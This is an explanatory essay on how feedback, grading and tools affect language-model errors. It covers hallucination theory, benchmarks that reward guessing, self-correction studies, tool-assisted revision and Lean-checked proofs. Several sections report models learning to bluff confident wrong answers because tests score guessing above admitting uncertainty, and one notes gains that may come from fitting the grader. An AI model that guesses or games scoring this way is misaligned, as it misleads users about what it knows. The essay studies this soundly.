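If all eight attempts are right or all eight are wrong, the differences are zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Developers therefore need problems that the model solves only some of the time.

This signal counts as external feedback because a wrong answer would have received a different reward. It is also much sparser than the pretraining signal. A model may write 10,000 tokens of reasoning and receive a single number that depends only on the final answer, so an attempt that reaches 25 through two errors that cancel out gets the same reward as one that reaches it through sound reasoning.

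OpenAI writes in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that its reasoning models learn through reinforcement learning to try different strategies and recognize their mistakes. Kalai and colleagues give a small example, in which models had to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-V3, a conversational model, answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, reliably gets the correct answer, 1, by spelling out the word and checking each letter. Kalai and colleagues think spelling helps because the model receives the word as tokens such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K" instead of as single letters. Reinforcement learning probably taught R1 to work this way, though the example doesn't separate the effect of the feedback from the effect of writing out the steps.

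Once a model is in use, its parameters normally stay fixed. A user who writes "No, Mark only has 20 trees" adds a correction to the context, and the model may use it for the rest of the conversation. The exchange doesn't change the model for other users unless the developer later trains on it. Some products save notes between conversations, which puts old corrections back into the context without changing the parameters. Agents, which act through tools, also receive the results of their actions while they work.

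Models do receive feedback in training. The claim that they lack it is closer to true of ordinary conversation, which is what Sutton had in mind. Many users take an answer and leave, and someone who discovers a week later that it was wrong has no reason to tell the chatbot. Even when they do, the correction rarely lasts. A model can therefore have had a lot of feedback on mathematics and programming but very little on, for example, whether its advice about a job interview worked.

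### Why training produces hallucinations

Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech argue that hallucinations come partly from the feedback models receive. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

Their explanation begins with an easier task than writing, which is judging whether a statement is valid. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true ones from the training text and half are random falsehoods. Any language model can take this test if you let a high probability count as a vote for "valid". The threshold is 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible false statements. For a model without a prompt, Kalai and colleagues proved that

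error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in judging) − |V|/|E| − δ,

where |V| is the number of valid statements and δ measures one kind of miscalibration. To find δ, take all the statements above the threshold and compare how likely the model is to write one with how often they appear in the training text.

The birthday of someone who never appears in the training text shows how this works. There is one valid date and there are 364 false ones. The model has no basis for preferring any of them, so it gives each a probability of 1/365. That is just under the threshold of 1/364, so it labels every date invalid. It is right about all the falsehoods and wrong about all the true statements, which makes its error rate in judging 50%. No date is above the threshold, so δ is zero, and the formula gives

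error rate in writing ≥ 2 × 0.5 − 1/364 − 0 ≈ 99.7%.

This is almost exactly what you would expect from picking a date at random, which is wrong 364 times in 365.

Such a model could avoid the error by writing "I don't know". Pretraining discourages this because it rewards a model for matching its training text, and obituaries and biographies give birthdays much more often than they describe them as unknown. Pretraining also tends to keep δ small. If the model made the statements above the threshold too likely overall, making all of them slightly less likely would improve its predictions, so training tends to reduce their probabilities.

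Kalai and colleagues estimate how many facts are like this from the facts that appear only once in the training data, using a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose the data contain ten statements of birthdays. Five give Albert Einstein's, three give Marie Curie's, and the other two are about two people who are each mentioned only once. Those two are 20% of the statements, so Turing's method estimates that about 20% of further birthday questions from the same source will be about people who aren't in the data. A model pretrained on such data should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

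Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, had already proved a version of this without prompts or "I don't know" answers. The newer version allows for both. With N training examples and a share s of them appearing once, the error rate for birthdays is, with at least 99% probability, no lower than

s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

For s = 20% and 100 million examples, the formula gives about 18% minus δ. With only 10,000 examples, the third term is about 90%, so the formula guarantees nothing, and the simple 20% rule therefore needs a lot of data.

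The proof also assumes that the facts have no pattern, so knowing a thousand birthdays doesn't help with the next one. Arithmetic is different, because the same rule covers 12 + 13 and 120 + 130. Kalai and colleagues attribute errors on tasks that have a pattern to other causes. The network may represent the task badly, as with the letters in "DEEPSEEK", the prompt may be unlike the training data, or the training data may contain the error. These causes are plausible, but the calculation about rare facts doesn't predict how often they operate, so it explains invented birthdays better than it explains why a model subtracts the neighbor's trees.

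### Grading that rewards guessing

Chatbots go through further training, which could teach them to admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues think that hallucinations persist because developers try to do well on tests that give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule, guessing someone's birthday at random has an expected score of 1/365, while "I don't know" scores zero, so guessing is always the better strategy. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro and Humanity's Last Exam, gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

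They propose changing the tests instead of adding new ones for hallucination. Each question would come with a confidence threshold t. A right answer would score 1, "I don't know" would score 0, and a wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t) points. A model with probability p of being right then has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero only if p is greater than t. For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (Kalai and colleagues print 2, which seems to be a slip.)

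Suppose two models take a test with 100 questions. Both can answer 60 correctly and have a 25% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. On those other 40, one model responds "I don't know" and the other always guesses.

| | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Usual score | Score with a 3-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admits ignorance | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| Always guesses | 70 | 30 | 0 | 70 | −20 |

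The usual score is external feedback, because it depends on whether each answer is right, but it doesn't distinguish a confident falsehood from an admission of ignorance. If Kalai and colleagues are right, more feedback of this kind would make the model on the bottom row more common. This is a problem for the simplest argument about feedback, since here the feedback is partly why the errors persist. But Kalai and colleagues also think that people learn to express uncertainty outside school, where inventing someone's birthday soon leads to embarrassment. That supports a better version of the argument, in which people get feedback that penalizes bluffing and models mostly don't.

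The link between tests and training is the weak point in Kalai and colleagues' argument. A benchmark score affects a model only if developers train on similar rewards or use scores to choose between versions of the model. Both are likely, but Kalai and colleagues support this link with the survey of benchmarks and the arithmetic of guessing, not with an experiment that changed the grading and measured the result. *OpenAI report claims its latest models hallucinate more* (Candid.Technology, 2025) described OpenAI's finding that its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini hallucinated more than earlier ones. Rewards for correct final answers could have trained them to guess, but the finding doesn't establish the cause.

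The scoring rule has limits too, some of which Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. It suits a question with one short answer better than a request for a biography, because a biography with one false sentence and a biography with ten would both count as errors. It also gives no credit for other useful ways of expressing uncertainty, such as asking what the user meant or answering "sometime in autumn". Several studies they cite have found that access to a search engine reduces hallucinations, but when a search finds nothing useful, the usual grading still rewards a guess.

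Hallucination is not inevitable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a calculator and a fixed list of questions and answers could say "I don't know" to everything else and never hallucinate. Their lower bounds apply to models that stay calibrated to their training text, and later training can make a model less calibrated. In OpenAI's tests on multiple-choice questions, GPT-4's probabilities matched its accuracy closely after pretraining and less closely after reinforcement learning.

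### Hallucination rates in late 2026

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test that penalizes wrong guesses, much as Kalai and colleagues recommend. Its factual questions cover six areas, including law, health and software engineering. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so a model with more wrong answers than right ones scores below zero. When the test appeared in November 2025, only 4 of 40 models scored above zero, and the best, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*.

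A year later the best score is 67, on a harder set of questions. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis, the benchmarking company that runs the test, removed questions that had become too easy. In its current results, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 79% of answers right. Its net score is 67, so about 12% of its answers must be wrong.

The published hallucination rate measures something narrower. It is the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that weren't right, including partial answers and refusals. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest rates, at 4%. Fable 5.2's rate works out to 12/21, or about 57%.

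This doesn't mean that more than half of what Fable 5.2 writes is false. A model can also have a low rate without knowing much. LFM3-1.7B, which is very small, has a rate of only 8%. The table compares Fable 5.2 with an invented model that rarely answers.

| | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 9 | 57% | 67 |
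| Invented cautious model | 30 | 3 | 67 | 4% | 27 |

The cautious model makes a quarter as many errors but leaves most questions unanswered. Which model is better depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. With the 3-point penalty, Fable 5.2 would score 79 − 36 = 43 and the cautious model 30 − 9 = 21. With a 9-point penalty, which corresponds to a threshold of 90%, Fable 5.2 would score −29 and the cautious model 3.

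Rates varied just as widely on the earlier version of the test. In June 2026, arrowtsx.dev's *Bigger models are not the way* (2026) listed Artificial Analysis's figures for several models:

| Model | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 94% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36% |
| GLM-5.2 | 28% |

The questions have changed since then, so these rates aren't directly comparable with the current ones. Still, some models decline to answer far more readily than others, even though their developers all compete on much the same benchmarks. Tests that reward guessing may encourage hallucination, but they evidently don't force every developer to produce a model that guesses.

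Memorized test questions don't seem to explain the results. Artificial Analysis keeps some questions private, and when it compared 86 models in October 2026, they scored on average 0.2 points lower on the public questions than on the private ones. But the test concentrates on difficult facts that a model has to recall, so its rates are a poor guide to how often a chatbot will be wrong about everyday matters or about questions whose answers it can look up.

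## Whether models can correct themselves without new information

The third premise of the argument about feedback is that errors stay uncorrected without it. This is too strong if models can find their own mistakes by rechecking their work. Researchers call this self-correction without external feedback, meaning that a model revises its answer without new information about whether it was right.

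Suppose a model writes that 47 × 36 = 1,682. The right answer is 1,692, and a quick check shows the error. Because 36 is a multiple of 9, the product must be one too, so its digits must add up to a multiple of 9, but the digits of 1,682 add up to 17.

Suppose the model cites a paper that doesn't exist. The title is plausible, the listed authors work in the right field, and nothing else in the text contradicts the citation. Rereading it usually won't reveal the problem.

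### The arguments on each side

The case against self-correction is that rereading adds no information about the world. Let W be a fact, C everything the model has to go on (its context and its parameters), and R its revised answer. The model computes R from C, perhaps with some random draws, so a theorem called the data processing inequality applies:

I(W; R) ≤ I(W; C),

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. If C doesn't settle who wrote a paper, no amount of further thought will. A revision can still change the answer, and it may replace a right one with a wrong one.

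The case for self-correction is that the theorem doesn't account for the computation needed to extract information. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of an encrypted message, which by the standard measure reveals an opponent's plans even to someone who can't decrypt it. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) cite AlphaZero, a program that became superhuman at board games using only the rules and practice against itself, yet learned almost nothing by the standard measures. They propose a measure for reasoners with limited computing power, under which computation can create information. Similarly, 47 and 36 determine their product, but a model still has to multiply them to get 1,692.

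Checking an answer can also take much less work than finding one. In the satisfiability problem, or SAT, the task is to make a logical formula true by setting each of its variables to true or false. With 20 variables there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations, but checking one takes a single pass through the formula. If a model checks answers more reliably than it finds them, checking its own answers should catch some of its errors.

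### Early gains that depended on the right answers

By 2023, several papers had reported that models reasoned better when asked to criticize and revise their answers. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that some of these experiments had used the correct answers to decide when to stop. A program compared each answer with the correct one and asked for a revision only if they differed, so the model never had a chance to change a right answer to a wrong one. With two retries under this procedure, someone guessing among five options could raise their accuracy from 20% to 60% by never picking the same option twice.

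Huang and colleagues repeated the experiments with and without this help. CommonSenseQA is a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

| Model and test | First answer | Revised only when wrong | Revised twice without help |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

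Accuracy fell in every case where it had previously risen. GPT-3.5 did especially badly on CommonSenseQA, possibly because the wrong options often look relevant and asking the model to review its answer pushed it towards one of them.

Another apparent gain came from a poor first prompt. On a constrained writing task, the revision prompt explained the task better than the first prompt had. When Huang and colleagues put the full explanation in the first prompt, the initial answers scored 81.8, and revising them lowered the score to 75.1.

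They argued that a well-trained model's first answer to a clear question should already be the best it can give, so a request for review only adds text that may lead it away from that answer. This assumes that the model made no slips and did all the computation it needed the first time. A reply, *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024), reported that models can correct themselves if the prompt is neutral and the program always picks the most probable token. But in the 2023 experiments, GPT-4-Turbo's score on GSM8K fell from 91.5% to 90% under the same conditions. That is a difference of three questions out of 200, and the reply reported no error bars, so neither result is strong evidence.

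The 2023 experiments also give evidence that extra computation helps. GPT-3.5 answered 76.7% of GSM8K problems correctly with one attempt, and 88.2% when a program took the most common answer from nine separate attempts. Copies of the model that debated each other, also producing nine responses, scored 83.0%. Separate attempts seldom make the same slip, so voting tends to remove slips, but not misconceptions that the attempts share.

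### When a second look pays

Whether revision raises a score depends on how good the first answers were. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, writes the change in accuracy as

Δ = (1 − a) × r − a × h,

where a is the accuracy of the first answers, r is the share of wrong answers that revision fixes, and h is the share of right answers that it spoils. Two of the cases show how much a matters. BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions about a passage.

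| | Llama 3.1 70B on BoolQ | Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were right | 2,921 of 3,270 (89%) | 230 of 1,319 (17%) |
| Wrong answers fixed | 122 of 349 (35%) | 381 of 1,089 (35%) |
| Right answers spoiled | 159 of 2,921 (5%) | 44 of 230 (19%) |
| Change in accuracy | −1.1 points | +25.5 points |

Both models fixed 35% of their errors. The larger one spoiled a much smaller share of its right answers and still ended up worse off, because it had so many more of them to lose. (The smaller model's 17% is suspiciously low. An older Llama of the same size got 55% on a sample of the same test in Długosz and colleagues' rerun, so the set-up may have held back its first answers.)

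Zhang tested 29 open-weight models on three tasks. Always accepting the revision lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and task, roughly as critics of self-correction would expect. Revising selectively works better. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, revising every answer cut accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, but a small program that used signs such as the model's confidence to decide when to revise raised it to 86.0%. These results are exploratory, and the program had learned from examples labeled right or wrong, so it relied on some earlier external feedback.

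The best evidence that easy checking helps comes from *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026), which compared SAT with other tasks and had models revise each answer once.

| Model | SAT, first answer | SAT, revised |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% | 82.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% | 93.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% | 92.7% |
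| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.0% | 100% |

On SAT, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro never changed a right answer to a wrong one when revising, and no model did so for more than 2.1% of all answers. On the very hard questions of Humanity's Last Exam, Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected 10.6% of the answers but changed 9.3% from right to wrong, so its score hardly moved. Across the parts of a third test, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, revision tended to help more where answers were easier to check (a correlation of 0.65). That correlation is less reliable than the SAT results because two other language models judged how easy the answers in each part were to check.

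An answer that is easy to check helps a model correct itself only if the model does the check. In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24, and anyone can check a solution in seconds. Yet in *Beyond Output Critique*, Rahmani, Wan and colleagues (2026) found that DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 84.7% to 52.0% when they asked it to criticize and revise its solutions. It worked better to ask the model to write out the quantities, the constraints and the type of problem before trying again. Over five tasks, this raised R1's average accuracy from 69% to 72%, while the usual methods of self-criticism lowered it to between 45% and 63%. OpenAI's o3-mini showed the same pattern. A request for criticism may just encourage the model to find fault, rather than giving it something to solve as a restated problem does.

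Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, give a more favorable picture. Their benchmark, CorrectBench, covers common sense, mathematics and programming. Here are the average changes for four methods that use no outside tools:

| Method | GSM8K | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chain of thought | +5.5 | −2.5 | −2.0 |
| Criticize, then revise (Self-Refine) | +5.3 | +6.7 | +22.1 |
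| Write and answer checking questions (CoVe) | +5.8 | +4.2 | +18.9 |
| Reflect on past attempts (Reflexion) | −18.8 | −10.1 | +0.7 |

On GSM8K, writing out the steps once worked as well as criticizing and revising the answer. The large gains on GPQA should be read with caution because the models started at 18.6%, below the 25% that guessing would score on the test's usual four-option questions. Something other than weak reasoning probably lowered the initial scores. Extra rounds of correction added little for DeepSeek-V3, and Tie and colleagues attribute this to checking habits it had already learned in training.

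### Errors in the middle of a chain of thought

A reasoning model can correct itself before it gives any answer. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*. They had each model write the first 100 tokens of a solution. Another model then planted an error, such as changing 1.5 to 15 or multiplication to division, and the first model continued as if it had written the error itself.

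In one problem, Eliza earns $10 an hour and 1.2 times as much for overtime. The altered solution used 1.5. Llama 3.3 70B first worked out an overtime rate of $15, then noted that the problem gave 1.2 and corrected the rate to $12. It managed this less than half the time, though. These are some of the scores on GSM8K:

| Model | No planted error | Planted error |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4% | 89.3% |
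| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2% | 66.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4% | 43.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1% | 41.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8% | 12.1% |
| Command R7B | 88.0% | 10.8% |

R1 and QwQ are reasoning models, and R1 recovered almost completely. The planted errors may have been easier to catch than natural ones. Many of them, like Eliza's overtime rate, contradicted the problem statement, which was still in the context, and a model is more likely to judge its own errors correct.

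Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, asked whether models fail to correct errors because they lack the knowledge or because they don't use it. He put the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer, and compared how often the model went on to reach the right result:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy when the error is its own) / (accuracy when the error is the user's).

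Fourteen models without reasoning training often corrected an error in a user's message but failed to correct the same error in their own. This blind spot averaged 64.5% across those models and was small or even negative in reasoning models.

The likely cause is the training data. Typical collections of example answers contain almost no words like "wait" or "however" that signal a change of course, because people prefer to write and reward polished answers. Solutions written by reasoning models contain many such words. When Tsui trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 of these solutions, the model's blind spot on altered GSM8K problems fell from 97% to 35%. It reached the right answer 55.6% of the time when the error was the user's and 36.3% of the time when the error was its own.

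Adding the word "Wait" after the error cut the average blind spot by 89.3%, without any training. But every answer in the benchmark contained an error, so this doesn't show how many right answers the same word would turn into wrong ones. The errors were also planted. When models failed to correct errors they had made themselves, they caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of those errors in a user's message. They may have lacked the knowledge to recognize the rest.

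Reasoning models often write "Wait" without prompting, as if they had just had an insight. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) examined over a million chains of thought, mostly from small models that they had trained on mathematics, crosswords and sliding-block puzzles. Only 6.3% contained a real change of approach. For their main model, answers that followed such a change were right 2.6% of the time, compared with 16.4% for other answers.

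That comparison exaggerates the harm. The model changed its approach most often on the sliding-block puzzles, which it almost never solved either way. On mathematics alone, the figures were 14.4% and 32.7%, and after accounting for the difficulty of each problem the gap was about 8 points. Even this gap doesn't prove that changing approach did harm, since a model may be more likely to change approach when an attempt is already going badly. But the data do rule out the idea that spontaneous changes of approach account for much of these models' success.

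Prompted changes did better. When d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro told the model to reconsider, its accuracy in mathematics rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. By their counts, the second pass corrected 23% of the wrong answers and made 23% of the right ones wrong. Accuracy rose because two-thirds of the first answers were wrong. At the same rates, a model that started well above 50% would have lost accuracy.

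*First Try Matters* (2025) also found that much of the visible checking in reasoning models does little to improve accuracy. The text after a model's first candidate answer took up 16.8% to 47.8% of its tokens but improved accuracy by only 1.4% to 3.5%. Some useful corrections probably happen before the model reaches that first answer.

R1's recovery from planted errors suggests that errors don't always persist without feedback. But R1 learned to reason through reinforcement learning on problems with known answers. Feedback during training seems to have taught it to correct errors later without feedback, much as a pupil learns to check sums alone after a teacher has marked hundreds of them.

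### When a user asks "Are you sure?"

A user can prompt a second look without supplying any information. Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026), in *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, gave five models about 5,100 simple math problems, roughly half of which lacked the information needed to solve them. They followed every answer, right or wrong, with each of three challenges in separate conversations: "Are you sure?", the same question naming the model's answer, and "Shouldn't it be 36?" (which was never the right answer). These are the results for the solvable problems, with ranges across the three challenges:

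| Model | First answers right | Right answers kept | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97% | 99% | about 5–10% |
| Phi-4 | 97% | 97–100% | about 5–10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 98% | 12–24% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 70B) | 95% | 57–69% | 62–70% |
| Mistral 7B | 85% | 63–92% | up to 62% |

GPT-4o and Phi-4 kept most of their wrong answers, while the DeepSeek model, a Llama trained to imitate R1, changed many of its right ones. DeepSeek corrected the largest share of its errors, but it had few to correct. By the formula above, asking "Are you sure?" after every answer would lower DeepSeek's accuracy from 95% to about 57% and barely change GPT-4o's. The correction rates for the strongest models are rough estimates, since Claude gave only about 50 wrong answers to the solvable problems.

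A challenge that follows every answer is not evidence of an error, but it gives the model a chance to check. The unsolvable problems show this best, because a careful reader can see that a number is missing. No model recognized more than 45% of these problems as unsolvable at first. When challenged, DeepSeek withdrew about half of its wrong answers to them, and GPT-4o only about 5% to 10%. Claude withdrew 34% to 46% after the two neutral questions but only 13% when the user suggested 36 as the answer. The suggestion led Claude to look for a different number instead of recognizing that the problem had no solution.

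### Which errors a model can find from within

Models are best at correcting errors that contradict information they already have. For example, a miscopied number conflicts with the problem statement, and a wrong solution to a SAT problem violates part of the formula. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023) reports a similar case. GPT-4 supported an answer with the claim that 13 is a factor of 9,677 (dividing leaves a remainder of 5), but correctly said the claim was false when asked about it separately, without being given any new facts.

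Errors caused by missing facts are harder to correct, though a model can sometimes detect that it is making something up. In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 suggest 1,000 titles on computer science topics, 46.8% of which did not exist. They then asked the model three times, in separate conversations, who had written each one. The answers tended to agree when the work was real, but GPT-4 often named different people each time when it was invented. Given one real and one invented title, this test would rank the real one as more likely to exist about 88% of the time.

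The test fails when an invented title suggests an obvious author. GPT-4 made up a book called *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making* and attributed it three times out of three to Hillier and Lieberman, who wrote the real *Introduction to Operations Research*. More recent models have the same weakness. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten models for references, and the share that could not be confirmed ranged from 11.4% to 56.8%, depending on the model. Of the references that a model repeated when asked again, 88.9% were real and the rest were unconfirmed. A model that detects an invented citation can delete it, but can replace it with a real one only if it can recall one.

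Human readers don't find these errors by reading either. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) cites a scan of 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference. The scan found a total of 100 invented citations across more than fifty papers, each of which three to five expert reviewers had approved. According to *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026), 66 of the 100 were complete fabrications, which anyone could have exposed by searching for the cited work.

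## What tools, tests and proof checkers correct

Programs that run a model's code, look up facts or check its proofs can catch errors that the model misses when it rereads its own work.

### One round of testing

Suppose a city keeps a file listing the number of trees in each park, one number per line, and someone asks a model for a Python function that adds up the numbers. The model can't see the file.

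1. The model writes a function that turns each line into a whole number and adds the results: `sum(int(line) for line in lines)`.
2. A test program runs the function on the lines "12" and "13". It returns 25, which is right.
3. The test program then tries two lines copied from the real file, "1,200" and "13". The function should return 1,213, but Python stops with the message `ValueError: invalid literal for int() with base 10: '1,200'`.
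4. The test program adds this message to the model's context. The model works out that the comma caused the failure and rewrites the function to remove commas first.
5. The test program runs both tests again, and both pass.

If the function had multiplied the numbers instead of adding them, the model could have found the mistake by rereading its code. Rereading would not reveal the comma, because it is in the file and not in the request or the code. A careful programmer might allow for commas anyway, but without the failed test would have to guess which of many possible oddities the file contained.

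The revised function would still crash on a blank line, which neither test included.

### Early experiments with tools

Researchers were connecting language models to tools before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) let Google's PaLM-540B look things up in Wikipedia. The model wrote a thought, issued a command, read the result and repeated these steps. It could open a page by name and read the first five sentences, find the next sentence containing a given phrase, or give its final answer.

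They used two tests, HotpotQA and Fever. HotpotQA questions require facts from at least two Wikipedia articles. Fever requires classifying a claim as supported by Wikipedia, refuted by it or neither.

| Method | HotpotQA | Fever |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 29.4% | 56.3% |
| Lookups without written reasoning | 25.7% | 58.9% |
| Lookups with written reasoning (ReAct) | 27.4% | 60.9% |
| Most common answer from 21 chains of thought | 33.4% | 60.4% |
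| The same vote, but with ReAct if no answer gets half the votes | 34.2% | 64.6% |
| ReAct, but with the vote if it doesn't finish in time | 35.1% | 62.0% |

Lookups helped on Fever but not on HotpotQA. To find out why, Yao and colleagues read 200 HotpotQA attempts, half of them successful, and classified the failures:

| Cause of failure | Chain of thought | ReAct |
|---|---|---|
| Invented facts or steps | 56% | 0% |
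| Faulty reasoning | 16% | 47% |
| Search found nothing useful | – | 23% |
| Right answer, worded differently from the answer key | 28% | 29% |

The two methods failed about equally often, so these shares are roughly comparable. Lookups nearly eliminated invented facts, but the model made other errors instead. It often got stuck repeating the same thought and command, and useless search results tended to disrupt its reasoning. Yao and colleagues think the fixed cycle of thoughts and commands made its reasoning less flexible. The search tool was also deliberately basic, and mostly worked only if the model had a page's exact name.

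Yao and colleagues also reported large gains in a text-based game of household tasks. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) traced such gains to worked examples that closely resembled the test tasks, and found that even replacing words in the examples with synonyms could affect performance. This criticism weakens the claim that ReAct improves planning, but it doesn't affect the finding about invented facts.

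Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *CRITIC*, measured more directly what a tool contributes. A model answered a question, used a tool to check its answer, wrote a criticism and revised. For factual questions, the tool was a Google search that returned a short extract from the top page. For mathematics, the model wrote a program, and the tool ran it and returned the result or an error message. Gou and colleagues then repeated the experiment without the tools, so that the model had to criticize its answers from memory. These are the scores for the version of GPT-3.5 behind ChatGPT:

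| Test | Tool | First answer | Revised without the tool | Revised with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigNQ | Search | 51.8% | 55.2% | 62.0% |
| TriviaQA | Search | 72.9% | 73.5% | 75.1% |
| HotpotQA | Search | 32.7% | 33.1% | 40.3% |
| GSM8K | Running code | 72.5% | 77.0% | 78.2% |
| SVAMP | Running code | 82.0% | 82.0% | 83.3% |
| TabMWP | Running code | 75.0% | 87.0% | 89.0% |

On the three factual tests, the average gain was 6.7 points with search and 1.5 without it. On the three mathematical tests, it was 7.0 points with the tool and 5.5 without. So the tool accounted for most of the improvement on facts but only about a fifth of it in mathematics. This would make sense if models can find many slips by rereading but can't supply facts they don't have.

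The mathematical tool was also a weak check, because it ran the program without a correct answer to compare the result against. A program that wrongly subtracts the neighbor's trees runs without error and prints 20. Exposing the mistake would take a test with the expected answer, 25.

Gou and colleagues also used a program that scores text for toxicity. GPT-3.5's chance of producing toxic text fell from 19% to 4% when it received these scores as feedback, but rose to 22% when it relied on its own judgment. The same program graded the final text, so some of the improvement may have come from GPT-3.5 learning to avoid what that program scores as toxic.

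Tools can also do part of a task instead of checking the model's work, as when GPT-4 used code to find the positions of letters in a shuffled alphabet.

### Proofs that a computer can check

A proof covers every case, including inputs that a test doesn't try. Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs precisely enough that a computer can check each step. Leonardo de Moura created the first version at Microsoft in 2013 to prove that code was correct, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026). Lean accepts a one-line proof that 12 + 13 = 25. If a model writes 26, Lean rejects the line and reports an error, which the model can use to revise its proof.

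The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth flow could break down by reaching infinite speed in a finite time. In September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that it can, along with a version that Lean had checked. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that the check gave mathematicians confidence in the result.

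OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company asked some groups of AI agents to prove that smooth flows never break down and others to prove that they can. Nearly 100 agents first solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity. OpenAI then moved agents to Navier–Stokes, gave them that solution, and passed useful ideas between groups. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the first agents had started.

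GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and get it to pass. According to OpenAI, the agents could run code while they searched for the proof, but Lean was used only after they had found it. The case is therefore strong evidence that a checker can certify a very long argument, but weaker evidence that a checker's feedback helped to discover it. GPT-6 Astra was much weaker than the model that found the proof, but that doesn't make the theorem less certain, because anyone can run Lean on the finished file without trusting either model.

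Until recently, few people had the time or money to check a long proof in this way. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (Cook, 2026) cites a 2005 estimate that translating one page of an undergraduate textbook into a formal language took 40 hours. If a page of research takes 20 times as long, OpenAI's 166-page paper would need 166 × 20 × 40 = 132,800 hours of human work. Cook compares this with the 17 hours OpenAI needed and concludes that the cost fell by four orders of magnitude. But those 17 hours used large-scale computing. A commenter on the post estimated the cost at one or two million dollars, about what 10,000 hours of a mathematician's time would cost. The commenter gave no source, but if the estimate is right, formalizing the proof cost roughly a tenth as much as it would have with people.

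Mathematicians now also use Lean to decide what is ready to publish. Computational Complexity reported that Tristan Buckmaster, who was working on related problems with AI's help, released three results that had passed Lean in September but held back a fourth because its check had not finished.

### What a proof checker leaves open

Lean guarantees that a theorem, as written in its language, follows from the axioms, but not that the theorem means what its author intended. For example, Lean defines subtraction on the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) to stop at zero, so it accepts a proof that 12 − 13 = 0 for those numbers. Someone who meant ordinary subtraction would have a valid proof of the wrong statement.

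The same thing could happen with Navier–Stokes. OpenAI's proof allows an outside force to act on the fluid but requires that force to be smooth. If the formal statement left out this requirement, the theorem would be easy to prove, since an infinite force could make the fluid infinitely fast. Lean would then accept a proof that doesn't solve the problem mathematicians care about.

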